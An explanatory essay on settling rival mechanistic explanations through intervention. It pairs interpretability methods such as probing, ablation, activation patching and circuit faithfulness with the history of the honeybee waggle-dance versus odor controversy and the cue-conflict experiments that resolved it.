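# Settling rival mechanistic explanations of model behavior through intervention

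## One behavior, two explanations

A mechanistic explanation of a system's behavior identifies the parts that produce the behavior and describes how they interact. Biologists explain cells and nervous systems this way, and AI researchers try to do the same for neural networks in a field called mechanistic interpretability. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training on data, so its developers can see every number in it and still not know how it arrives at an answer.

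Millière and Buckner contrast mechanistic explanation with re-description in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. Every language model multiplies matrices and predicts the next word on every task, so describing a model this way cannot explain why it gets a particular sum right. A mechanistic explanation in terms of the model's parts can be tested. If a certain part produces the behavior, changing that part should change the behavior in a predictable way. Researchers call a deliberate change to one part of a system an intervention.

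Behavior alone often fits more than one mechanism. A stored table of sums and a procedure for carrying digits give the same answer to every sum in the table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about whole models. Two models can match on every input and output while one relies on features that hold up in new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts. Mechanistic explanations that fit the same observed behavior are rival explanations, and more observation of the same kind supports them equally. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetized and the other not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

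Biologists had a long dispute of this kind over how honeybees find food. A forager, a bee that already visits a food source, may return to the hive and perform a figure-eight "waggle dance" that corresponds to the food's direction and distance. Recruits, bees that have never been to the food, follow the dance, then leave the hive and arrive there. Two explanations fit this behavior. Karl von Frisch held that recruits use the direction and distance shown in the dance (the dance-language explanation). His critics held that recruits leave the hive after a dance but find the food by smell alone (the odor explanation).

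### Two cues that always agree

In a simpler case, an animal or a small network has to choose between a left door and a right door. A lamp (cue A) and a tone (cue B) both mark the correct door on every trial, and the subject chooses correctly 1,000 times out of 1,000. Both "follow A" and "follow B" fit all of those choices, and more trials of the same kind would not distinguish them. The experimenter then puts the lamp on the left and the tone on the right. Now "follow A" predicts left and "follow B" predicts right, so even a single choice is evidence for one over the other. This is a cue-conflict experiment, which is set up so that the causes proposed by rival explanations would produce different outcomes.

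Real subjects make mistakes, so each rule gives a probability rather than a certainty. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the size of the update:

odds of A against B after a result = odds before it × (probability of the result under A ÷ probability of the result under B)

Suppose a subject following the lamp goes left on 90 percent of these conflict trials, and a subject following the tone goes left on 10 percent. One choice of the left door multiplies the odds in favor of "follow A" by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Three such choices multiply them by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, provided that slips on one trial do not make slips on the next more likely. Someone who began at even odds would end up about 99.9 percent confident in A over B. Someone who began at 100 to 1 against A would now favor it by about 7 to 1. On a trial where lamp and tone agree, both rules give the correct door a probability of 0.9, so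 the ratio is 1 and even a thousand such choices would leave the odds unchanged.

The calculation compares only the rules that someone has proposed. "Follow whichever signal is stronger" might also predict left at 0.9 if the lamp was bright and the tone faint, and then three left choices would support it exactly as much as "follow A". The factor of 9 also depends on both sides committing to their predictions beforehand. If a defender of "follow B" can say afterward that the tone was too quiet to count, that rule's predicted probability of a left choice rises toward 0.9, and most of the evidence against it is lost.

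### The parts of a transformer

To run this kind of test inside a language model, an experimenter has to know what can be changed. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Training fixes the model's weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights and a given input, so they differ from one prompt to the next.

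Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing these models that much later work has adopted. At each token's position the model carries a list of numbers called the residual stream. The list is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones. It begins as a vector that stands for the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that the final state is a running total:

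final state = starting vector + what every attention head added + what every MLP layer added

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much to take from each position in the text so far and, separately, what to copy from there. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. Heads and neurons therefore each add their own term to the stream, and *Weight Patching* (2026) uses both as its basic units of intervention.

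The model converts its final state into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Many experiments track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probability, because a part that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference behaves more like a sum of contributions from the model's parts, apart from a rescaling step called layer normalization. Because contributions add up, different mechanisms can produce the same output. For example, a logit difference of 3 might come from one head that adds 3, or from one that adds 4 and another that subtracts 1.

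A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behavior. Millière and Buckner give the example of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the "sat" that followed the first "cat" and raises its logit. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it. The two heads and the connection between them make up the circuit.

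### Decoding information and showing that the network uses it

Researchers can look for a mechanism by testing what information a network's activations contain. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. High accuracy shows that the information is present in some form, but not that anything later in the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

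The problem is worse in the two-door example, because as long as lamp and tone always agree, a probe trained to report the side of the tone will score perfectly on a network that registers only the lamp. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods, chiefly causal interventions, to confirm them. Joshi and colleagues work through the case of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there. This doesn't establish the causal claim that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might be encoding something else that drives both the activations and the refusal.

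Testing for use means changing the activations. The simplest change is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with something else. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the part's average activation over a dataset.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation that the same part had on a different input.

The choice of replacement value matters because zero has no special meaning for most activations. If an activation was never zero during training, setting it to zero may make the network fail by putting it in an unusual internal state. Bereska and Gavves (2024) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that breaking a behavior this way does little to identify the relevant circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, but they generally prefer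 replacing activations with those from another input. These replacements tend to keep the network closer to its normal range and let the experimenter choose which information to change.

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, the technique of copying an activation from one run of a network into another and measuring the change in output. Millière and Buckner describe it as three forward passes, a forward pass being one complete run from input to output:

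1. Run the model on "The capital of France is". It answers "Paris". Store the activations.
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin". Record the output.
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activation of one part with its stored value from the France run, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

If the third run outputs "Paris", or if the logit difference moves clearly in that direction, then the part carries information that separates the two prompts, and later computation uses it. The experimenter repeats the third run for each part of interest. The procedure becomes an interchange intervention when a proposed algorithm predicts the output after each swap.

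Patching can find only the parts of a model whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts reveals the parts that process the politician's identity. It misses any part that represents only that the answer should be a country, because that part's activation is much the same in both runs. Similarly, in the capital-city example, a part that is essential for both prompts can appear to have no effect.

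### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A part of a model is necessary for a behavior if the behavior fails without it, and sufficient if restoring that part alone brings the behavior back. Patching can test either by copying activations between a "clean" run, which shows the behavior, and an altered, "corrupted" run. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests necessity, and copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests sufficiency.

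These tests can give conflicting results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two parts, A and B, that feed a third. In one version the third part needs both inputs, and in the other either input is enough. Patching A alone gives the following results.

| How A and B combine | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | No effect | Behavior breaks |
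| Either one enough | Behavior returns | No effect |

An experimenter who ran only one of the two tests would miss A in one of the two circuits. The bottom row matters most for removal experiments. Suppose the subject at the two doors can use either the lamp or the tone. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a careless experimenter would conclude that the subject uses neither.

A component can also pass a sufficiency test without producing the behavior by itself. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only that neuron's clean activation restores the answer. But that activation already includes the information the head copied, so the test is no evidence that the neuron produces the answer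 by itself.

For a whole circuit, the corresponding measure is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behavior. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and compares the outputs. If the full network gives a logit difference of 4.0 and the circuit alone gives 3.6, the circuit recovers 90 percent. Size also matters, because a circuit containing the whole network would score perfectly but explain nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80 percent of the performance with 1 percent of the parts more impressive than recovering 90 percent with 10 percent. Researchers also check that the circuit has no unneeded parts (minimality) and that no part outside it matters to the task (completeness).

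A high faithfulness score is weaker evidence for a circuit than it looks, because quite different circuits may reach the same score. This raises the question of identifiability, or whether the evidence a method allows singles out one explanation. Sharkey and colleagues report that the score also depends on how the experimenter carries out the ablation. A circuit that matches the network well on average over a dataset can still match it badly on individual inputs. Some attention heads consistently push against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can recover more than 100 percent of the network's performance while giving a worse account of how the network works.

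## Why early bee data fit both explanations

Both sides in the bee dispute agreed that the dance corresponds to the location of the food, but they disagreed about whether recruits use that information. Researchers' ability to read the location from the dance does not settle the question, just as an accurate probe does not establish that a model uses the information the probe decodes.

### What the dance encodes

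A returning forager usually dances in the dark, on a vertical comb. She runs straight ahead while wagging her abdomen, loops back to her starting point, runs again and loops back on the other side. Seeley, in *How Karl von Frisch deciphered the waggle dance*, gives the code in its modern form. The angle between the straight run and straight up on the comb matches the angle between the food and the sun's compass direction. Counting angles to the right as positive:

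angle of the run from vertical = compass bearing of the food − compass bearing of the sun

If the sun is due south, at 180 degrees, and the food is at 220 degrees, the forager runs 40 degrees to the right of vertical. When the sun has moved to 230 degrees, she runs 10 degrees to the left of vertical for the same food.

The run lasts longer when the food is farther away. In *Decoding the Language of the Bee* (1973), von Frisch reported that it lasts about half a second for food 200 m away and about four seconds for food 4,500 m away. Longer runs slow the whole dance, and he discovered the distance code by timing the dance with a stopwatch. In the first series of counts in his *Die Tänze der Bienen* (1946), foragers averaged 10.9 runs in 15 seconds for food at 100 m, 6.2 at 500 m and 4.0 at 1,500 m.

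The direction code is fairly accurate. One afternoon in September 1945, with food 200 m to the west, von Frisch recorded 24 dances at angles between 53 and 75 degrees from vertical, most of them at 60. The average angle was 12 degrees off the true direction, and at noon the same day the error was 1 degree.

### Von Frisch began with odor

In the early 1920s von Frisch thought that a dance merely roused other bees, which then searched in every direction for the flower scent they had smelled on the dancer. This was close to the view he later opposed. In a 1924 lecture he rejected the idea that dancers might signal direction and distance. He had always fed his bees close to the hive, where recruits do search in every direction.

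Von Frisch also misread the dances. Foragers with nearby food seemed to run in circles, and he thought this "round dance" announced nectar and the waggle dance announced pollen. Seeley explains that von Frisch's sugar water stood near the hive while the pollen came from farther away, so food type and distance varied together, like the lamp and the tone at the two doors. In 1944 von Frisch separated food type from distance by offering sugar water at both 12 m and 280 m. Over two days he saw 104 dances by the near group, all round dances, and 98 by the far group, all waggle dances. Slow-motion video has since shown a brief waggle in the round dance too, so Seeley treats the two as one dance.

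Von Frisch first counted searching recruits that same summer. To tell foragers from recruits, he painted colored dots on the foragers, using a scheme that could number up to 599 bees, described by Menzel and Daumer (2025) in *Karl von Frisch*. On August 10 he fed ten numbered bees 10 m from the hive and set out two lavender-scented plates without food, one at 10 m and the other at 150 m. Recruits made 340 visits to the nearer plate and 8 to the farther one. Three days later he moved the food to 300 m. A plate 15 m from the hive then received 8 visits, and one at 300 m received 61.

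He saw at once that odor could explain this. A forager at rich food opens a scent gland near the tip of her abdomen, and the smell might have drawn recruits to the whole area around the food, including the far plate. To check, he put plates at the same distance as the food but in other directions. Hardly any recruits came, and he concluded that distance signaling had been "a beautiful dream". His reasoning was sound if the dance conveyed distance alone, but he did not yet know that it also conveyed direction, so a good control led him to reject an idea he later accepted.

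### The fan and step experiments

Von Frisch later turned these trials into two standard designs. In a fan experiment on August 30, 1955, he brought numbered foragers to a feeding place 600 m east of the hive, using sugar water so weak that they hardly danced. He then set out seven scented plates without food, 550 m from the hive and 15 degrees apart. Once they were in place, he switched to strong sugar water with the same scent, which started the dancing. Observers counted the recruits at each plate for 50 minutes. In this and eleven similar experiments, many more recruits came to the plates toward the food than to the others.

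In a step experiment, all the plates lie in the direction of the food, at different distances. Von Frisch reported one with food 2 km away and a three-hour count, and ran others at up to 4,400 m. Recruits came mostly to the plates near the right distance. He excluded arrivals at the food itself from both kinds of count because the feeding bees and their scent would attract recruits whatever the dance conveyed.

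Von Frisch argued that no local smell could guide a bee over such distances. But the plates that recruits favored were also nearest to the food and the foragers. On the day of the 1955 experiment, a light wind blew from the east-northeast, roughly from the food toward the hive, and could have carried odor into the sector the dances indicated. His critics also suggested that recruits had gathered at the middle of the fan because the smell from all the plates overlapped there. Von Frisch had good evidence against this from earlier trials. When he put the food at the edge of the fan or beyond it, the recruits went there, and they followed when he moved it 15 degrees outward.

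### How recruits might find food by smell

The critics were Adrian Wenner, a biologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his colleague Dennis Johnson. By 1967 they had worked out a detailed alternative. In their account, a recruit learns a mixture of odors from the dancer, including the food, the plants around it and other bees that have fed there. She leaves the hive and flies 200 or 300 m downwind, or farther if the wind is strong. This takes her clear of the hive's smell and puts her downwind of food sources near the hive. Then she searches for the odors she has learned and for the smell of bees already feeding. Most recruits fail in this search. Experienced foragers do not need directions, because a familiar scent in the hive is enough to send them back to a place they remember.

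Friesen (1973), in *The Search Dynamics of Recruited Honey Bees, Apis mellifera ligustica Spinola*, set out to test whether recruits find food by the dance or by odor. He reasoned that their success should depend heavily on the scent of the food, the number of foragers and the wind if they rely on odor alone, but on none of these if they can rely on the dance alone.

When he cut the foragers at a dish from ten to five, arrivals fell to less than a quarter. Fewer foragers also meant fewer dances, so he repeated the test with two hives sharing one feeding place and reduced the foragers from only one of them. Arrivals from the other hive also dropped sharply, although it still had ten foragers. In another test he removed the scent from the food after two hours, and recruits almost stopped coming.

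This is good evidence against the claim that the dance is enough by itself, but much weaker evidence against the dance-language explanation, because von Frisch had always said that scent guides recruits once they are near the goal. Friesen also found searching bees concentrated along the foragers' flight path, with some upwind and downwind of it in a crosswind. He attributed this to odor that the foragers spread as they flew. But the dance indicates the same path, so recruits following the dance would be found there too.

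Flight times cast more doubt on von Frisch's strongest claim, that the dance lets newcomers "fly rapidly and with certainty" to the flowers. Friesen collected figures from three studies whose authors favored the dance-language explanation. Successful recruits took an average of 3.2, 8.5 and about 13 minutes to make flights that should have lasted around 30 seconds. In two of the studies, only 32 and 13 percent of the bees that followed a dance ever found the food. Bees that knew exactly where to go would have found it faster and more often, but these results could fit bees that got a rough direction from the dance and then searched by smell.

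### Sealed glands, a flat hive and detours

Von Frisch had tried to rule out odor in three ways, beginning with the scent gland. In September 1944 he suspected that foragers were leaving a "scent road" in the air for recruits to follow. He painted shellac over the foragers' glands so that they could not open, and repeated two trials that he had just run with the glands working. One feeding place was in a meadow and the other on a lakeside path, in opposite directions from the hive. Von Frisch recorded these numbers:

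| Feeding place | Foragers' glands | Recruits at the food | Visits to a plate 25–30 m from the food | Visits to a plate in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow, 300 m | Working | 178 | 257 | 3 |
| Meadow, 300 m | Sealed | 190 | 228 | 1 |
| Lakeside, 250 m | Working | 362 | 39 | 4 |
| Lakeside, 250 m | Sealed | 80 | 30 | 2 |

Recruits still flew in the right direction without a scent trail. The drop from 362 to 80 at the lakeside food fits his view that the gland attracts bees at close range, though the two trials took place on different days with different oils. In the meadow trial, bees burst their seals six times, and recruits often opened their own glands when an assistant gripped them with tweezers. He corrected both problems at the lakeside.

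Sealing the gland removes only one odor, however. The foragers still carried the scent of the food and its surroundings. Wenner and Johnson added that newly arrived recruits often open their own glands before landing, and that the strong smell of shellac might make the feeding place more distinctive. In 1967 they listed the gland's scent among the things that attract recruits, but Wells and Wenner (1973), in *Do Honey Bees Have a Language?*, wrote that it does not attract undisturbed bees. If so, the odor explanation does not depend on the gland's scent, and sealing the gland does not test it.

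The second control changed the dance but nothing outdoors. On a horizontal comb, a dancer cannot use gravity to indicate direction, but if she can see the sun or blue sky, she points her run straight at the food. Von Frisch therefore laid a hive on its side and screened off the sky. The foragers, feeding 230 m away, now danced in all directions, and recruits visited scented plates on all four sides of the hive without favoring the side with the food. He then stood the hive upright, and within ten minutes the recruits were flying toward the food and had stopped arriving at the plates on the other three sides.

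This was the hardest result for the critics to explain. Foragers visited the same food in both halves of the test, so any odor they left there should have attracted recruits in both. Wells and Wenner replied that they preferred to compare two stations at the same time, and in 1970 they ran such an experiment with dances that carried no direction. Their foragers danced on a horizontal surface under diffuse light, and only 50 of the 1,793 dances seemed to indicate a direction. One station had stronger sugar water than the other, and recruits still arrived mainly at the station that the more active dancers were visiting.

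So recruits can favor one place over another without directions from the dance, and a preference between two stations does not by itself show that they used those directions. But the experiment does not explain why von Frisch's recruits changed course when he stood the hive up. The critics' best remaining objection was that the upright half came second, so recruits might have had time to fly out repeatedly and learn where not to go. Wenner and Johnson had asked for experiments short enough to prevent this. The objection is strained, though, because the learning would have had to take effect within minutes of the hive being turned.

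For the third control, von Frisch trained foragers to fly around a mountain ridge or a tall building to reach food on the far side. Their dances indicated the straight line through the obstacle, which they had never flown. Observers on top of the obstacle saw recruits flying over it. The recruits could not have been following a scent trail, because the foragers had left none there, and von Frisch thought the obstacle also blocked the smell of the food. Wells and Wenner recount that in one of these tests, 23 recruits reached the food in 90 minutes, while 8 came to a scented plate on the ridge and 3 to plates off to the side.

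Wells and Wenner answered that nobody knew what routes the 23 had taken or how long they had searched. More importantly, the odor explanation never required recruits to follow the foragers' route. A bee searching widely by smell might cross the ridge too. The detour rules out a scent trail, but the critics were not proposing one. Eleven visits to the plates are also too few to show much about where recruits were searching.

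### The 1967 exchange

Wenner and Johnson published their challenge in *Science* early in 1967, and von Frisch replied there that November, with an answer from the two critics printed alongside. Much of the argument concerned Wenner's distance experiments. He placed four stations in a line, 200, 300, 400 and 500 m from a hive of dark bees, all with the same food and scent. A second hive, of lighter bees, stood off to one side. By feeding its foragers at several stations, he could put bees and their smell at places that the dark foragers had never visited. The dark recruits arrived as follows:

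| Where foragers fed | 200 m | 300 m | 400 m | 500 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark bees at 400 m; no light bees | 10% | 14% | 74% | 2% |
| Dark bees at 500 m; light bees at all four | 6% | 43% | 42% | 9% |
| Chance pattern around the middle of the line | 12% | 38% | 38% | 12% |

The first row is what the dance-language explanation predicts. In the second row, every dance by the marked dark foragers indicated 500 m, yet only 9 percent of the recruits went there. The chance pattern is close to the 1:3:3:1 split expected for the number of heads in three coin tosses. Recruits from the light hive, whose foragers were dancing for all four stations, had the same distribution as the dark ones. Wenner and Johnson thought this looked like a search guided by probability, with no particular goal. They claimed that a simpler interpretation accounted for the earlier results, but did not claim to have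 disproved the dance-language explanation, which they thought no experiment could do.

Von Frisch had several objections, mostly to a similar trial in which dark bees fed at 400 m and light bees at 200, 300 and 400 m. Recruits on their way to 400 m had to fly over the two nearer stations, where 51 light bees were feeding and giving off scent. A southerly wind of about 4.6 m per second would have kept the recruits low, where odors could easily divert them. He also objected that Wenner gave his foragers strong sugar water from the start of training, so they danced while he was still moving the dish outward. These dances would have roused recruits that lost the group, roamed the area and could later turn up at any station. Von Frisch used weak sugar water until the test began.

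The objections are plausible but don't fit the numbers perfectly. If feeding bees diverted recruits on the way to 500 m, many should have stopped at 200 m, the first station they passed, but only 6 percent did. Von Frisch noted that trees screened that station, which may be the reason. Still, he was explaining a bad result with a factor he had not included in a numerical prediction beforehand. If scent can divert recruits by an unknown amount, the dance-language explanation fits the scattered arrivals about as well as the odor explanation does.

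The two sides also disagreed about which bees to count. In a separate test of direction, Johnson reported that 78 percent of recruits had arrived on the correct side. Von Frisch excluded those that had landed at the food, where the foragers were, and got no more than 56 percent. Wenner and Johnson objected that the excluded bees were obviously recruits. They wanted equal numbers of bees feeding at every station, because when foragers feed only at the target, their odor can explain why recruits arrive there. But when foragers feed at every station, their odor can also explain why recruits following the dance end up at the wrong one.

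### Does the dance have to have a use?

Some supporters of von Frisch appealed to evolution. Martin Lindauer, his former student and co-worker, argued in 1971 that every structure and behavior in nature has a special function, and that bees therefore probably used the information in the dance. *How Animals Communicate* includes the related complaint that the critics had no explanation for the "remarkable coincidence" between the dance and the location of the food.

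Wells and Wenner countered with the oriental fruit fly. Males will fly half a mile upwind to methyl eugenol, a chemical that their females do not produce and that probably has no food value, and feed on it until they die. A striking behavior therefore need not be useful. They admitted that the example is extreme, and a fly's response to a chemical lure is not much like a routine that bees perform every day. It is reasonable to think that the dance does something for the colony, but a dance that only roused recruits and let them smell the dancer would be useful too. The match with the food's location might then be a by-product of the forager's own flight. This is easy to imagine on a horizontal surface, where she takes up the same angle to the sun that she held in the air, but harder to believe on a vertical comb, where she has to convert that angle into one relative to gravity.

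Experiments can measure the benefit directly. *Honeybee colonies achieve fitness through dancing*, a later study, compared colonies whose dances carried direction information with colonies whose dances did not. Colonies without direction information recruited less effectively to syrup feeders. When colonies foraged from natural food sources, the information sometimes increased how much food they collected and sometimes made no difference. This variation would have been hard to predict from the principle that every behavior has a function.

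In most of the early experiments, the dance indicated the same place where the foragers fed and left their scent. James Gould, a biologist who later ran experiments to distinguish the two theories, judged that their predictions had been virtually identical.

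## Cue-conflict experiments on bees

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs foragers that feed in one place while their dances point to another. Recruits that use the dance should turn up where it points, even if no forager has been there, while changing the dance should not affect where recruits arrive if they rely on smell alone. James Gould found a way to do this and published the results in *Science* in 1975 as *Honey bee recruitment*.

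### A dance that recruits misread

When bees dance on a dark vertical comb, straight up stands for the direction of the sun. If a bright lamp shines on the comb, they take the lamp for the sun and measure the angle of the dance from it instead. Gould combined this with painting over some bees' ocelli, the three small, simple eyes that a bee has on top of her head besides her two large compound eyes. Bees with painted ocelli need a brighter light before they respond to it.

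Gould painted the ocelli of his foragers and used a lamp bright enough to reorient the unpainted recruits but not the painted dancers. The dancers went on measuring their angle from vertical while the recruits measured it from the lamp. Counting angles to the right as positive, recruits that use the dance should then make a predictable error:

direction recruits fly = direction of the food − angle of the lamp from vertical

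The same forager dances 40 degrees to the right of vertical for food at 220 degrees, with the sun at 180. If the lamp is 60 degrees to the right of vertical, her run points 20 degrees to the left of the lamp. Recruits should therefore fly 20 degrees to the left of the sun, toward 160 degrees, although the food is still at 220. The paint is essential because if the dancers also responded to the lamp, they would shift their dances by the same 60 degrees and the two errors would cancel.

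Gould set out six stations that trapped arriving recruits, so he counted each recruit once and none could fly home and dance for the station she had found. In his experiment A, he moved the lamp three times, so the same foragers, flying to the same food, sent recruits toward different stations in turn. Of the 135 recruits that arrived, 78 came to the station that the dance indicated at the time. An even spread over the six stations would have put about 22 there. Only 14 went to the food that the dancers were visiting.

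Smell could explain this result only if an odor outdoors moved whenever Gould moved a lamp inside the hive. Wind might favor one station over the others, but it would not switch to a new station each time the lamp moved. The result also avoids the objection that recruits in von Frisch's flat-hive test might have learned where not to go. In Gould's experiment the favored station kept changing, so anything recruits had learned from earlier flights would have sent them to the wrong place.

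Bayes' rule shows roughly how strong the evidence is. Suppose a cautious supporter of the dance-language explanation had predicted that one recruit in three would reach the indicated station, whereas an even spread would send one in six there. Each arrival at that station doubles the odds in favor of the dance, and each arrival at another station multiplies them by 0.8. With 78 arrivals at the indicated station and 57 at the others, the odds grow by a factor of about 10¹⁸. The true factor is smaller, because recruits that followed the same dance or flew in the same wind are not independent. Even so, someone who began with strong doubts about the dance would have to give them up.

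### Why the two laboratories disagreed

Gould also used Wenner's method of training foragers, and the effect of the dance almost disappeared. Of 322 recruits, 60 came to the indicated station, close to the 54 expected from an even spread. The same calculation now lowers the odds to about 1 in 20 million, which is strong evidence that these recruits made little or no use of the dance's direction.

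Gould concluded that recruits may use the dance together with odor, or odor alone, depending on the conditions. This explains how two careful laboratories could get opposite results for years. They trained their foragers differently, so they may have been describing different behavior in the same species. Gould's totals support von Frisch's view that Wenner's training method affected the results, but the totals alone do not show which part of the method mattered.

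Both sides had usually argued as though recruits had only one way of finding food, and each had blamed the other's data on a faulty experiment. Since recruits have two mechanisms available, an experiment can show only which one they used under its conditions. A wild colony may meet conditions like von Frisch's on one day and like Wenner's on another.

Gould did not entirely vindicate von Frisch. He found that the layout of von Frisch's experiments had exaggerated how accurately recruits follow the dance. An array of scented plates can easily have this effect, because a recruit that flies roughly the right way can finish her search by smell. The plate where she lands therefore reveals little about how far off course she had been. Measuring the accuracy of the dance itself requires either controlling the dancer or recording the recruit's flight.

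### Mechanical dancers

Gould's dancers were still living foragers that had visited the food and carried its smell home, whereas a mechanical dancer has never visited the food. In 1989 Axel Michelsen and colleagues reported that a mechanical model could recruit bees, and they used it more systematically in *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model* (Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues, 1992).

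The model carried a scent and reproduced the air vibrations found close to a live dancer. A computer controlled its movements, so the experimenters could change one component of the dance without changing the rest. They counted the bees that approached scented baits at different distances and directions from the hive. In some trials all the components of the dance agreed, and in others they gave conflicting information about the food's location. These cue-conflict trials tested which part of the dance recruits use to find the food, which Gould's lamp experiments could not test.

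The wagging run was what Michelsen and colleagues called the "master component" of the dance. The figure-eight path around it did not seem to convey information. The dance had to include both sound and wagging, even though each conveyed distance and direction and the two were largely redundant. Both findings can hold because a signal can be needed to get a response and still carry information that another signal also carries. A removal test alone would have found that both signals were necessary, and an experimenter might have concluded that one gave the distance and the other the direction.

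Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*, pointed out that Michelsen's team had not reported that any bee followed the model's dance, had not filmed what happened around it in the hive, and could not track recruits on their way to the test sites. They also noted that the sites were scented, so odor might have guided the bees that arrived there. The missing observations inside the hive matter more than the scent, because a scent that is the same at every site cannot explain why bees favor the one a dance indicates. Without those observations, nobody knows whether the bees that reached the sites had followed the model.

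Landgraf and colleagues built their own robot, RoboBee, from a sponge wrapped in plastic foil. It waggled 13 times a second, vibrated a plastic wing and gave out drops of sugar water. They fed bees at two sites, A and B, each 200 m from the hive, and removed the feeders before the tests. The robot then advertised either the site where a bee had not recently fed or a third site, C, that had never held food. The dance therefore indicated a different site from the one the bee remembered.

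Over 13 days the team saw 80 cases of bees following the robot for at least three waggle runs. Only six of the followers carried number tags, and the team tracked four of them by radar.

| Bee | Sites where she had fed | Site the robot indicated | Waggle runs followed before the flight | Where she flew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ng62 | A | B | 31 | To B, then to A |
| ng71 | B | C, 30 degrees from B | 47 | Between B and C at first, then toward B |
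| ny18, first flight | A and B | A | A few, without real interest | To B |
| ny18, second flight | A and B | A | 14 | To A |
| ny18, third flight | A and B | B | 29 | To B, then to A |
| ny47 | A | B | 3 | To A |

We would expect this pattern if bees read the robot's dance when they follow it closely and otherwise rely on memory. But there is very little data, and Landgraf and colleagues call it anecdotal. Ny18 already knew both sites, so her changes of destination could mean the dance prompted her to choose between remembered places. Ng71 ended up near the site she knew. Only ng62 flew first to an indicated site where she had never fed, and one bee is not enough to rule out chance.

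### Following recruits by radar

Counting bees at a station records only arrivals there, but harmonic radar can follow a bee's whole route. Experimenters attach a tiny transponder to the bee's back. It returns the radar pulse at a different frequency, which distinguishes the bee from reflections off the ground. Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) used this method in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance* to measure how well recruits turn the dance into flight.

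The researchers released 19 recruits at the hive and carried another 17 elsewhere before releasing them. The dance and any smell from the feeder lead a recruit released at the hive to the same place. The cues conflict for a displaced recruit, because flying the direction and distance in the dance takes it to a spot with no food, no foragers and no smell of either. The displaced recruits flew to such spots, following the dance much as if they had started from the hive.

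For recruits released at the hive, the average end point of the directed part of the flight was within 6 m of the feeder. This average shows that the recruits had no consistent bias, but it doesn't show how far a typical recruit was from the food. If one bee stopped 50 m to the left of the feeder and another 50 m to the right, their average end point would be exactly on it. The bees then began to search, and only two of them found the feeder.

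### What the critics could still say

Wenner kept to the odor explanation, and he and Patrick Wells restated the case for it in a 1990 book, *Anatomy of a Controversy*. Their strongest evidence was still that recruits were poor at finding the food. Only two of the recruits tracked by radar found it, which at first seems to support their case too.

The flight paths suggest a better explanation. A recruit first flies fairly directly to roughly the right area, then searches there without precise directions, so a long flight time can include a short direct flight and a long search. This account also predicts that recruits will usually fail to find food that has no scent or visual cues. In a later radar study by Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, all 21 recruits released at the hive flew toward the indicated place, so they clearly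 had some information about its location. But that information was not enough to find the feeder, a plain plastic jar with no scent, and none of them landed there.

The critics could also argue that the bees were flying from memory. If a familiar smell prompted a forager to return to a place she remembered, she would also fly straight, and if displaced she might fly her usual route from the wrong starting point. But the recruits tracked by Wang and colleagues, though experienced foragers, had never visited the area of the feeder, so a smell could not have reminded them of food there.

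Scent matters in the last stage of the flight, as both sides had held, and the radar data contradict von Frisch's claim that recruits fly "with certainty" to the flowers. The odor explanation cannot account for the first stage, especially when displaced bees fly to places with no odor source.

### Do recruits follow a vector or use a map?

Given that recruits use the dance, there are still at least two accounts of what they get from it. On the vector account, a recruit learns only a direction and a distance, and flies that vector from wherever she starts. On the map account, she matches the vector to her memory of the landscape and forms an expectation about a particular place. Both accounts predict the same destination for a bee that leaves from the hive, so ordinary flights again can't distinguish between them.

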